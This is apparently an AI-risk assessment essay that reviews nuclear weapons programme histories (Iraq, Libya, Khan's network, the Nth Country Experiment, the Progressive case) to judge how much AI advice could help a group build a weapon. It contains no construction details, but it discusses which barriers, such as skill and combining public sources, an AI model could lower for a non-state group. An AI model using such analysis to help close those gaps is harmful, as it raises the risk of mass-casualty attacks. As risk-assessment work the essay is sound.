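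In Britain the weapon itself caused more of the delay, or came close to doing so. The material was late, but the team was also still struggling with the bomb's design and assembly in the final year. Britain is therefore better evidence than the Soviet Union that practical engineering problems take time even when people know what they want to build. We still cannot tell how much time, because the team was working towards a test date of 1952 set by the government.

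### First tests that worked

As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish in the mid-1990s, every country after the United States succeeded with its first test. A source told them that rumours of an earlier Indian failure were false, although India had met a serious problem. One would expect new programmes to fail often if the skill were very hard to re-create. They concede that this record counts against a strong version of their view, in which the knowledge is tied so closely to one place that others can hardly acquire it.

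The successful first tests are easier to reconcile with a weaker version of the tacit knowledge argument. Fissile material cost far more than design work, so a state had good reason to prepare for years before using any. Teams could make their mistakes in the laboratory, where outsiders did not see them. Livermore, by contrast, held its first test barely six months after opening, with an untried design and material that others had produced. Differences between first tests therefore reflect how carefully each organisation prepared more than how much it had to learn.

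Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, present a similar puzzle. The United States took just over seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China less than three, and only France was slower, at about eight. The Soviet figure counts a 1953 device of a limited type. The Soviet Union tested its equivalent of the American weapon in November 1955, which still took a little less time than the Americans had needed. Holloway believes Soviet scientists found the crucial idea themselves.

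MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for this second step, and the designers they interviewed were also more confident about the written science behind it. But each country already had a team that had built an atomic bomb, so speed at this stage does not show that tacit knowledge was unimportant. The American figure is also a poor baseline, because doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb would work took up some of those seven years, and later programmes knew that it did.

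### Knowing that it can be done

Later programmes had this advantage with the atomic bomb too. Before August 1945, a government had to consider that it might spend a fortune and get nothing. After Hiroshima, it knew that a bomb was possible and that an early failure was no reason to give up. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle. He still has to learn to balance, but he won't decide after a few falls that it can't be done.

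The claim that a bomb was feasible had much more effect in the Soviet Union after everyone had seen at Hiroshima that it was true. A British report with that conclusion reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria distrusted the source. Stalin approved a small project the following year, but it still had a low priority in the spring of 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he made it the most urgent task in the country.

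Other countries learned from each other in the same way. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. China's test in 1964 suggested that a country did not need to be highly industrialised to build one. Newcomers could also see from earlier successes which broad approaches worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this let the Soviet Union concentrate its early effort, although Holloway stresses that the Soviets still pursued every route to fissile material.

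Published sources gave Chinese scientists little help when they began looking for a way to make a hydrogen bomb. They borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and read through them all. Zhang writes that they found only one useful sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Edward Teller's. The newspaper did not explain the idea. The scientists worked it out themselves, and China carried out its first hydrogen bomb test in December 1966.

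Any new programme already has the advantage of knowing that nuclear weapons work. An AI model cannot add to that advantage, except perhaps by persuading people that others have overcome a particular difficulty.

### How much the record supports

To measure how much Fuchs's papers helped the Soviet programme, one would need to know how long the same scientists would have taken without them. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, but that is the wrong comparison for this purpose, because the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and its west was in ruins. Holloway thinks the Soviet scientists would have been slower without the papers. The CIA, writing in 1946, years before Fuchs was exposed, thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb at some point from 1950 onwards. The Soviet Union had one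 in 1949, so if the CIA's guess was any good, the papers may have saved anything from a few months to several years.

The documents may therefore have helped a lot while still leaving an enormous amount of work. The histories support the second point fairly well. In every case with a detailed record, people who knew what they were trying to build still ran into practical engineering problems, and solving them took a large organisation with many kinds of experience. This was true even in Britain, where some of those people had been at Los Alamos. I would put less weight on how many years each programme took, which depends so much on fissile material, or on the differences between copies and originals.

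The record is much less informative about a small group that already had fissile material. Only Livermore clearly began with fissile material, and it had the American government behind it. The other programmes aimed to build an arsenal and treated their first bomb as a step towards better ones, so they may have employed more people and taken more care than a single crude weapon would require. Most of them also began before a country could buy much of the necessary equipment abroad, as Iraq and Libya later tried to do. But they could hire hundreds of trained specialists, which a group in hiding could not do.

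## Why did programmes that could buy equipment still stall?

The early programmes had to invent or build many of their own tools. By the 1980s a government could buy much of the equivalent equipment, which already incorporated its makers' skill. A newcomer might therefore have less to learn than the early histories suggest. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that commercial equipment makes the job easier, and ask how much easier. They treat Iraq as an experiment on this question because international inspectors examined its programme in unprecedented detail after the 1991 Gulf War.

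Iraq had most of what the objection calls for. It had money, ample computing power and a fairly large number of people with scientific and technical training. Its staff had searched the open literature thoroughly and found a great deal, and had bought equipment from companies in Germany and at least six other industrial countries. Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served as inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 might have been worth $5–10 billion.

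Yet Iraq had no weapon. After 29 inspection campaigns there, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, reported no indications that Iraq had built a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. The Iraqis had also drawn up at least five weapon designs without settling on a final one. An American weapons designer who assessed the designs thought that all were primitive but that each improved on the one before, so the Iraqi designers were evidently learning.

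### Stalled or interrupted?

Whether Iraq's programme looks stalled depends partly on when it began. If it began in the mid-1970s, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say, Iraq had been trying for roughly fifteen years without building a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no weapons programme until June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was supplying. On her account, the Iraqis had been working for less than ten years and were on the threshold of success when the war stopped them. She also suggested at a seminar that Iraq could have had a weapon during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, though the summary by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2017) gives only her conclusion.

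Scholars disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. Davis and Kay's article describes a factory that put the country 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for one, but this was a forecast about a plant that had yet to produce that material. Other scholars think Iraq was much further away. Saddam himself may not have known how close Iraq was. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the Iraqi scientist Imad Khadduri copied the programme chief's secret papers in 1991 and found "blatant exaggeration" in a report that Saddam had received the year before.

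So Iraq is weaker evidence than it first appears, because running out of time after a decade doesn't show that the programme could never have succeeded. Iraq does show fairly clearly that a great deal of money, foreign equipment and published knowledge did not produce a quick result.

### The raid and the intercepted purchases

The raid on Osirak is the obvious alternative to a lack of skill as an explanation for Iraq's difficulties. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the raid may have destroyed Iraq's intended source of plutonium and forced the country to take a harder route to fissile material. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. But in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she writes that Iraq wanted the reactor at Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable one, not to make plutonium for weapons. She also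 thinks the attack made the Iraqis far more determined.

If she is right, the raid started the weapons programme but also made the work more difficult. It may also have deprived Iraq of some tacit knowledge, since people gain experience at a reactor built for learning. But the raid cannot explain what Braut-Hegghammer calls the programme's "gross inefficiencies", which came later and were Iraq's own doing.

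Foreign authorities also intercepted some of Iraq's purchases. This probably mattered less, because Iraq still managed to buy much of what it wanted. One missing item can hold up a whole project, but MacKenzie and Spinardi do not treat the interceptions as decisive. Iraq also bought its equipment when export controls, the rules on selling sensitive goods abroad, were looser. Governments tightened them after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought.

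### Seven thousand scientists and too few skills

MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the view that Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel" was its "lack of skilled personnel". The programme had 7,000 scientists, but a person can have a good degree in physics or metallurgy and no experience of the work required. Even with its purchases, Iraq had to develop much of the technology itself, using whatever its own metallurgists, chemists and electronics engineers already knew. It had little success in hiring people from earlier weapons programmes or working alongside them for long. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that people still need tacit knowledge to use black-boxed equipment well, and that a buyer cannot order this knowledge with the equipment.

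The argument risks being circular, because once a programme has failed it is easy to say that its staff must have lacked skill. The sources also disagree about which fields Iraq was weak in, and foreign governments were no clearer about this while the programme was running. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misjudged the Iraqis because they expected Iraq to start where other states had left off, when it was repeating much of the early work.

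The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more of the blame on management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that rulers in developing countries have thwarted their own projects by undermining their scientists' professionalism. He thinks scientists and engineers work well when they have ample resources, control their own work, and care about the project, usually out of national pride. Dictators tend to give them the money and then interfere. In Iraq, Hymans says, the interference became "utterly asphyxiating" after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took charge in 1987.

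Several scholars discussed the book with Hymans in an online forum, published as McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that the dates do not fit Hymans's argument very well, because Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987 and they had little to show for it. Kampani blamed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist who ran the programme, for his own authoritarian style, which included compartmentalising information and restricting contact between colleagues. Kampani also thought Hymans had overlooked Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry. He asked why the same government had succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, since Saddam ruled over those projects too.

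Hymans replied that Saddam always "had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", even before Kamel arrived. He welcomed the idea of comparing different technologies within one country but did not explain Iraq's other successes, which are a problem for his account. If dictatorship ruined scientific work in general, it should have ruined those projects too, so something about the nuclear programme must have made it more vulnerable. One possible explanation is that it had a greater need for scarce skills.

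Poor management and a shortage of skill would also have made each other worse. People pick up tacit knowledge from colleagues, so a manager who keeps them apart wastes what little experience they have. Engineers can't learn from a colleague who has already solved their problem if they don't know she exists. Even if Iraq employed enough capable people, they might not have worked effectively as a team.

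Events after 1991 fit this reading. Sabah Abdul Noor, a former bomb designer, told The Washington Times in 2003 that there had been no point in trying to revive the programme. "To do a project, you have to be together," he said, and by then the scientists were scattered and watched by inspectors. They also had no material or equipment, so it is unclear how much losing the team mattered by itself. But Abdul Noor listed it as a separate loss, even though most of the scientists were still alive and presumably remembered their work.

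### Does interference explain the wider slowdown?

Hymans argues more broadly that nuclear programmes have become slower as the technology has become easier to get. According to his figures, cited in the introduction to the roundtable, seven states tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, taking an average of seven years. Ten states have started since 1970. By 2013 only three had succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), taking an average of 17 years. Six had failed, and the outcome in Iran was still open.

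If equipment and published information were the main obstacles, one would expect nearly the reverse. Hymans thinks the difference lies in how states organise and manage their nuclear work. A review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concluded from his case studies that organisation and management make "all the difference" between getting the bomb and failing.

But the two groups of states are not very alike. The first included the richest and most industrialised countries, while most of the later programmes were in developing countries. A treaty in force since 1970 also commits most states not to build nuclear weapons. The average of 17 years comes from just three programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, complained that Hymans set aside other explanations too quickly, especially how badly a government wanted the bomb. The United States worked fast because it was fighting a world war,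 whereas Brazil's need for a weapon shrank as its security improved.

Fuhrmann also found cases that fit the theory poorly. Hymans expects nuclear programmes to struggle in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where the ruler governs through personal loyalty and can ignore the rules. Stalin's Soviet Union was such a state, yet its nuclear programme, run by a secret police chief, was the second most efficient in history. Mao's China was another neo-patrimonial state. The United States had the fastest programme, but it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses.

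Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people can overcome. He gave much of the credit in China to Nie Rongzhen, a general who protected his scientists from political campaigns. This is believable and fits the importance of leaving experts alone. However, a theory that allows for a protective general in one dictatorship and a destructive son-in-law in another explains programmes afterwards better than it predicts them. Hymans also called the index crude and said he did not place much stock in it.

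Braut-Hegghammer's book on Iraq and Libya, *Unclear Physics*, makes a related argument that depends less on the leader's personal conduct. According to Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016), she thinks both dictators weakened the state to secure their own power, and then could not manage or keep track of their nuclear programmes. A personal dictatorship can build a bomb, in her view, if it has a strong state. She also denies that either leader made the bomb his top priority, although MacKenzie and Spinardi had described Iraq's programme as determined and high-priority. If she is right, the programmes were slow partly because the leaders chose to put other goals first.

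### Khan's customers

Libya tried to buy its way round the problem more directly than Iraq had. Its main supplier was A.Q. Khan, who had stolen plans for enrichment equipment from a European company, used them in Pakistan's programme and then supplied other countries. Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete, ready-to-run system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Muammar Qadhafi, the country's ruler, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. If the whole system had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to make a weapon.

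Libya's difficulty was more basic than Iraq's. Braut-Hegghammer told the VCDNP seminar that almost every Libyan initiative soon halted, mainly because the programme struggled to find people. The Libyan authorities believed at one point that they were only five years from a bomb, but she judged that they did not come close, whereas Iraq almost succeeded.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, has studied Khan's network for two decades. In his 2005 article *Ringing In Proliferation*, he found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to shorten their programmes by much, and argued that they lacked tacit knowledge. They relied on a few central suppliers, such as Pakistan, instead of sharing what they knew with one another, so he advised governments to concentrate on the suppliers.

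In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery goes further and argues that the network slowed its customers down. He distinguishes between getting hold of a technology and being able to use it. The plans Khan had stolen were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not record the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan had to work through these problems, and then Iran and Libya inherited them. Neither had the industry to make the equipment easily, so both kept depending on foreign suppliers. Khan said that the two countries "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had a motive to say so, since it made his sales look less harmful, but his account matches what others found in Libya.

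The trade also exposed the buyers. American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network and knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 the interception of a ship carrying equipment to Libya helped bring the network down. The investigation also revealed parts of the customers' plans, and Libya gave up its programme.

Montgomery's claim that Khan's help did not speed these programmes up much is better supported than his claim that it slowed them. Whether Libya lost time depends on what it would have achieved without Khan, which is probably very little. North Korea used Khan's technology well and soon made the equipment itself. But Khan's network had helped it with uranium, and its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the purchases did little to bring that test forward. They probably helped North Korea build a larger stockpile later.

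### South Africa's smaller programme

South Africa's experience is evidence that a nuclear programme need not be enormous. Of the states that started programmes since 1970, only South Africa succeeded fairly quickly, and it later gave up its weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi ask whether most programmes were needlessly ambitious and laborious, and they name South Africa as a possible exception. By contrast, observers thought Iraq's programme was "grandiose" if its aim was only a crude weapon. Some of the effort and demand for skill in Iraq may therefore have come from its leaders' ambitions rather than from what a first weapon requires.

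South Africa did have experienced people, however. Besides the laboratory heads who had trained in the United States, it had many engineers and technicians who had gained experience through foreign cooperation on civilian nuclear power. That cooperation did not directly help the weapons programme, but it raised the general competence of the people available to it. South Africa also scores well on Hymans's index of government capacity. Its success is therefore evidence against the idea that a weapons programme needs a huge workforce, but the workforce may still need to be skilled.

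A comparison of two countries supports few further conclusions. South Africa suffered no air raid like the one on Osirak, and no war scattered its scientists. Its programme was also modest only by the standards of other states. It had government money and protection, national laboratories and industry, and fissile material produced by the state, none of which a non-state group would have.

### Kemp's challenge to export controls

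R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks governments have misunderstood what holds states back from building nuclear weapons. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on his study of 21 national programmes that had worked on one common method of enriching uranium, and on his interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen states had developed the technology independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

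Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". Existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied, and he thinks no such controls can reliably stop a country now. Tools that were advanced when the United States designed its policy in the 1950s have long been ordinary. He wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want the bomb, such as fear of their neighbours or a desire for status.

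In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed Kemp's article. He doubted that one article would end the argument Americans had been having since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, but he thought Kemp's conclusion deserved substantial debate.

Montgomery partly answers Kemp, although he uses some of Kemp's own evidence. Kemp estimated that Pakistan took six years to complete its enrichment equipment from the stolen plans, whereas countries that had developed their own took two years on average. The comparison is rough because they were not all building the same thing, but it helps to explain how both men could be right. States that could easily develop the technology had little reason to buy it, so the ones that went to Khan were often the least able to use what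 he sold. Export controls may do little to stop states that can develop the technology themselves, yet still cause a lot of trouble for those that try to buy it.

Kemp allows for this. He told MIT News that one thing remains hard: "States must know how to run a research and development program." He thinks political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. His study covered how states produce fissile material. It did not cover weaponisation, the stage that turns the material into a weapon, let alone what a non-state group could do.

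### Would better advice have helped?

These programmes lacked information, among other things. If someone had explained the choices behind the plans that Khan stole, his engineers and customers might have avoided some of their trouble. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which the original designers could have shared. Iraq still had to do a lot of theoretical work and experimentation after its successful literature search, and good advice might have shortened that work.

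Better answers would not have helped Libya much, because it had too few people to put them into practice. Iraq had the people but often kept them from working together. Saddam might have benefited from an independent expert who could tell him that the 1990 report was exaggerated. Kampani considers this a general weakness of secret programmes, because rulers cannot judge technical work themselves and secrecy cuts them off from the institutions that would normally check it. An adviser who saw only what the staff chose to report would also have trouble judging the work.

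The debate over foreign nuclear assistance is the most relevant to advice, because assistance often includes experts and training as well as equipment. Hymans argues that it helps well-run programmes a great deal, but helps badly run ones much less and sometimes harms them. In Yugoslavia, for instance, foreign links gave scientists a way to leave, and when the country's leader, Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, too few remained to build it. Hymans also cites a supporting statistical study by Montgomery. Fuhrmann disagrees, and thinks Iraq and Libya would have had a better chance of success if civilian assistance had trained more of their people.

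Both sides of that dispute assume that a programme needs capable people to make use of help, but they disagree about whether weak programmes would have kept and used those people. If Hymans is right, advice would have widened the gap between South Africa and Libya, because the stronger programme could have done more with it. However, none of these states had an adviser that its engineers could question at any hour. With good answers, a few capable people might have needed fewer colleagues, though we cannot tell from these histories how many fewer.

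## How far does public information go?

In the 1960s Livermore tried to find out whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified sources for a country without the bomb. American analysts had spent years guessing which country would be the fourth to get it. After France tested one in 1960, they began to worry about the "Nth country", whichever country might be next, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

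### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the Livermore laboratory. None had trained in the parts of physics that matter most to weapons. Selden, for instance, had worked on liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the three as typical of the physicists Livermore hired. But James Frank, the weapons designer who presented the laboratory's side of the experiment, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

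The physicists could read anything unclassified. They could also ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments, as long as the staff used only what was in the open literature. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, explains that the physicists had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might give something away. The staff answered questions but volunteered nothing. Frank compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists said afterwards that much of the problem was coming up with the right questions.

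The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but the physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after two and a half years. Much of the work was part-time, and they put in about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other paperwork. Selden found it "incredible how we kept underestimating the time". They had also let scientific interest guide some of their choices, and Livermore's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The time they took is therefore a poor guide to the minimum such a design would need.

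### Was the design any good?

In April 1967 Livermore told the physicists to assume that their weapon had been tested, and gave them the results. They then spent more than a year briefing officials around the country. Decades later Dobson told journalists that Frank had taken them aside after their last briefing and said that the weapon would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

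In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that anyone outside the government can call the experiment a success. Two Livermore reviewers checked the design with computer codes that the physicists had never seen, and their results disagreed with the physicists' predictions. They wrote that confidence in the predicted energy seemed "unwarranted". Censors removed the figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the disagreement was small or meant that the design would fail. Wellerstein gives little weight to a remark that Dobson remembered decades later. He guesses that the explosion would have been much weaker than the one at Hiroshima, if there had been one at all.

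Documents that the National Security Archive has since collected make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. Frank told officials at the briefings that it had, and that its success was not secret. The State Department called the design "workable" in an announcement at the time. But the released text does not define success, and Frank may have meant only that experienced designers found the design believable. The physicists made the stronger claim that their weapon was credible without a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest that beginners should not have that kind of confidence.

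Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. Livermore excluded the production of fissile material, which Frank called the first major technical problem, as well as engineering and fabrication, and nobody built anything. An appendix to the laboratory's summary report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. When the physicists wanted an experiment, people at one of the world's two most experienced weapons laboratories carried it out for them. The three therefore needed little hands-on skill of their own, and the result is almost no evidence of whether they had any.

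Popular accounts often conclude more than the experiment supports. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) concludes that three people with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb, which goes somewhat beyond the public evidence but at least concerns design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment could not show that, because it never tested the know-how needed to make a bomb. Frank did not draw this conclusion. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider "knowledge and understanding" much harder to transfer.

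It seems that by the mid-1960s very good physicists could get far in designing a weapon on paper with a library and some expert help. They would gain little, except perhaps time, from an AI model that explained the published physics. Weaker physicists might gain more, because a model can suggest questions as well as answer them, and Livermore's staff were under orders not to suggest any.

In the 1970s, the students John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow became known for designing nuclear weapons on paper. Their designs drew the same criticism, that nobody had good reason to be confident the weapons would work.

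### The Progressive case

The United States has a legal category, Restricted Data, that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. It applied to the Nth Country physicists, who needed security clearances to read their own work. In 1979 the government tried to apply it to a magazine, and the category now complicates the testing of AI models.

*The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics, on how the hydrogen bomb works. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), Morland had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that some of it had never been published, and that public facts could become dangerous,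 and therefore open to censorship, once someone had combined them.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and stopped publication of Morland's article. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also thought that assembling public information took skill, because Morland had to recognise what was relevant and either ask the right questions or guess well.

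Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and move faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. He thought keeping the article secret could delay other countries even if they would eventually work out the same ideas. This view of explicit knowledge is close to Dennis's view of tacit knowledge as a "show slower".

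The order achieved little. While it was in force, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on hydrogen bombs. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said in a recording from the broadcaster MPR (1979) that his magazine had submitted the article as evidence in its appeal, but that the court would not even let him say whether it was accurate. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how the case ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying the published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen who had also worked out the secret. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article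 appeared in November 1979.

The lawsuit made the article far more interesting. Readers also learned from it that the government thought Morland had got something right, which ordinary readers could not otherwise have known. A Physics World review of Wellerstein's later history of nuclear secrecy describes this as a pattern from the 1970s onwards, in which efforts to hide bomb designs drew more attention to them. By the time *From classified to commonplace* (2008) appeared, the secret of the hydrogen bomb was in children's textbooks.

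Nuclear secrets can stay secret, but we hear about the ones that get out. Nearly sixty years after the Nth Country Experiment, censors still withhold the list of publications its physicists used, and nobody seems to have reconstructed it in public. The secret in the Progressive case was unusually hard to keep because it was a general idea that a clever outsider could piece together from hints. A large body of test results or workshop experience is much harder to guess, and textbooks that explain the idea of a hydrogen bomb have not made one easy to build.

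The government's lawsuit failed, but its argument about combining public facts is stronger now than it was in 1979. Morland needed persistence and access to scientists to produce his article. A language model can quickly read and combine many public sources, so the labour of collecting them protects a secret less than it did then. This does not mean that a model can tell which sources are right, and someone who cannot judge its answer may end up with one that is well organised but wrong.

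### Could a small group make a crude weapon?

Both episodes concerned weapons for states. Livermore asked for a weapon powerful enough to matter in foreign policy, and Warren was worried about medium-sized nations. A terrorist group might accept a much weaker weapon, since, as Wellerstein points out, even a small nuclear explosion could kill enough people to satisfy it. The Nth Country Experiment is therefore poor evidence about terrorism, whether or not the design would have worked.

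In the 1970s, Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, warned that someone might divert fissile material from the civilian nuclear industry. He argued that a group with such material could make a crude but workable weapon with knowledge and equipment that anyone could get. The journalist John McPhee brought his views to a wide audience in *The Curve of Binding Energy*. Taylor was confident enough to suggest that one of the American laboratories should build and explode a crude bomb without using any secret information. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi know, nobody took up the idea.

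Teller disagreed with Taylor. In 1993 he called it a myth that anyone could make a nuclear explosive from start to finish in a garage without being discovered. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this dismissal peremptory. It also doesn't fully answer Taylor, because Teller was talking about secrecy as well as skill. A project could fail because the police discover it, even if its members have the necessary skill.

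Taylor and four co-authors, including J. Carson Mark, another Los Alamos veteran, gave a more careful answer in 1987. They still concluded that terrorists with fissile material could build a weapon, but they put much more emphasis on what the terrorists would need to know. The group would need the direct participation of people with a thorough knowledge of several quite different fields. Written descriptions of the necessary work existed, but they thought the work "most unlikely to proceed smoothly" without someone who had experience of the particular techniques. Even with such a person, they expected substantial problems.

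MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed that Taylor had apparently changed his mind on only one technical detail. His later article reads very differently from his earlier warnings mostly because it stresses different points. Both can be true if a crude weapon is possible for a group with the right specialists but very difficult for one without them. Looking back after the September 2001 attacks, Selden similarly thought terrorists could certainly do it "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

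Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because the experts on every side knew things they could not publish, and readers have to decide whom to trust. Designers of sophisticated weapons might overrate the skill that a crude one needs, or underrate it because people who have had a skill for decades tend to forget how they acquired it. Nobody is known to have tried the low-skill route, so there is no record of success or failure against which to check the experts' opinions.

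MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that the 1987 article was closer to the truth, but concluded that a low-skill route to a crude weapon "cannot, therefore, be ruled out". This conclusion is somewhat more credible because it goes against their own thesis. If such a route exists, much of the tacit knowledge they found in the weapons laboratories is needed only to make better weapons, and a group that wanted a crude one could do without it.

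### How much would be left for AI to add?

If crude weapons are easy to make, a group that already has the fissile material needs little help from AI. Uplift, *p*₁ − *p*₀, cannot exceed 1 − *p*₀, the group's chance of failing without AI. For illustration, if such a group had a 70 per cent chance of making a weapon without AI, then AI could add at most 30 percentage points, however good it became.

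If the 1987 paper is right about the skill required, *p*₀ may be very low for a group without the right specialists, which leaves much more room for uplift. But the paper also argues that written descriptions are not enough, so a model's advice would have to be better than those descriptions to make much difference. AI would matter most if the group mainly lacked something a patient expert could explain, such as which of two published accounts to believe or why a first attempt had failed. It would matter less if the group lacked manual skill or a sense of when something looks wrong.

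The dispute also affects how much depends on control of fissile material. If *m* is the chance that a group obtains enough of it, the chance that the group ends up with a weapon is *m* × *p*₀ without AI and *m* × *p*₁ with AI, assuming that AI does not change *m*. If Taylor's early warnings were right, *p*₀ was already high in the 1970s, and keeping fissile material out of reach has been the main protection since. If they were wrong, lack of skill has been a second protection, which AI might weaken.

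## Which barriers are informational and which are material?

There are four kinds of barrier to building a nuclear weapon: lack of material, lack of skill, organisation, and exposure to detection. The effect of an AI model that only answers questions depends on which of these barriers advice alone can lower.

### Four kinds of barrier

The material barrier consists of fissile material and the plants and equipment for making it. Advice alone cannot supply these, but it can help someone who already has everything else. Kemp found that more than a dozen states had developed one enrichment technology independently, and a state with engineers, factories and money might do so somewhat faster with good advice. A non-state group has no industry to put such advice into practice.

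Advice affects the knowledge barrier more than any other. An AI model can pass on most explicit knowledge. The main exception is secret knowledge, which a model trained on public text would have to work out, as Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb.

Advice helps less with tacit knowledge. It could supply much of the relational kind, which people could have explained but didn't. Someone learning a physical skill would still have to practise, though perhaps for less time with advice. People pick up collective knowledge by working with those who have it, and advice is a poor substitute for that.

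Organisation means bringing and keeping people, money and authority together. The early American programme shows how this differs from knowledge. Dennis writes that a physicist in Washington demonstrated nuclear fission as soon as news of it reached the United States, but researchers could not interest the armed services in a weapon. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which accomplished little. Vannevar Bush, who took over the government's research effort in 1940, commissioned three studies from the National Academy of Sciences before he asked for a much larger programme. Roosevelt gave his initial approval only in October 1941. The army later chose General Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, to run the project, and Dennis thinks it needed his managerial skill.

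Advice can help a manager plan, but he may ignore it, and it doesn't give him money or authority. Iraq employed thousands of scientists who could have told Hussein Kamel that he was interfering too much, so a lack of advice was probably not the problem.

Exposure to detection is the chance that police, inspectors or intelligence agencies discover a project in time to stop it. It depends largely on what those agencies do, and advice to the group does not change that. According to the Department of Energy's budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, AI could make the United States better at detecting proliferation, or help adversaries carry it out and conceal it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model these two effects as a race.

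The barriers also affect one another. A group that recruits more specialists gains skill, but it has to pay and manage them, and each recruit is one more person who might go to the police.

### Why inspectors concentrate on fissile material

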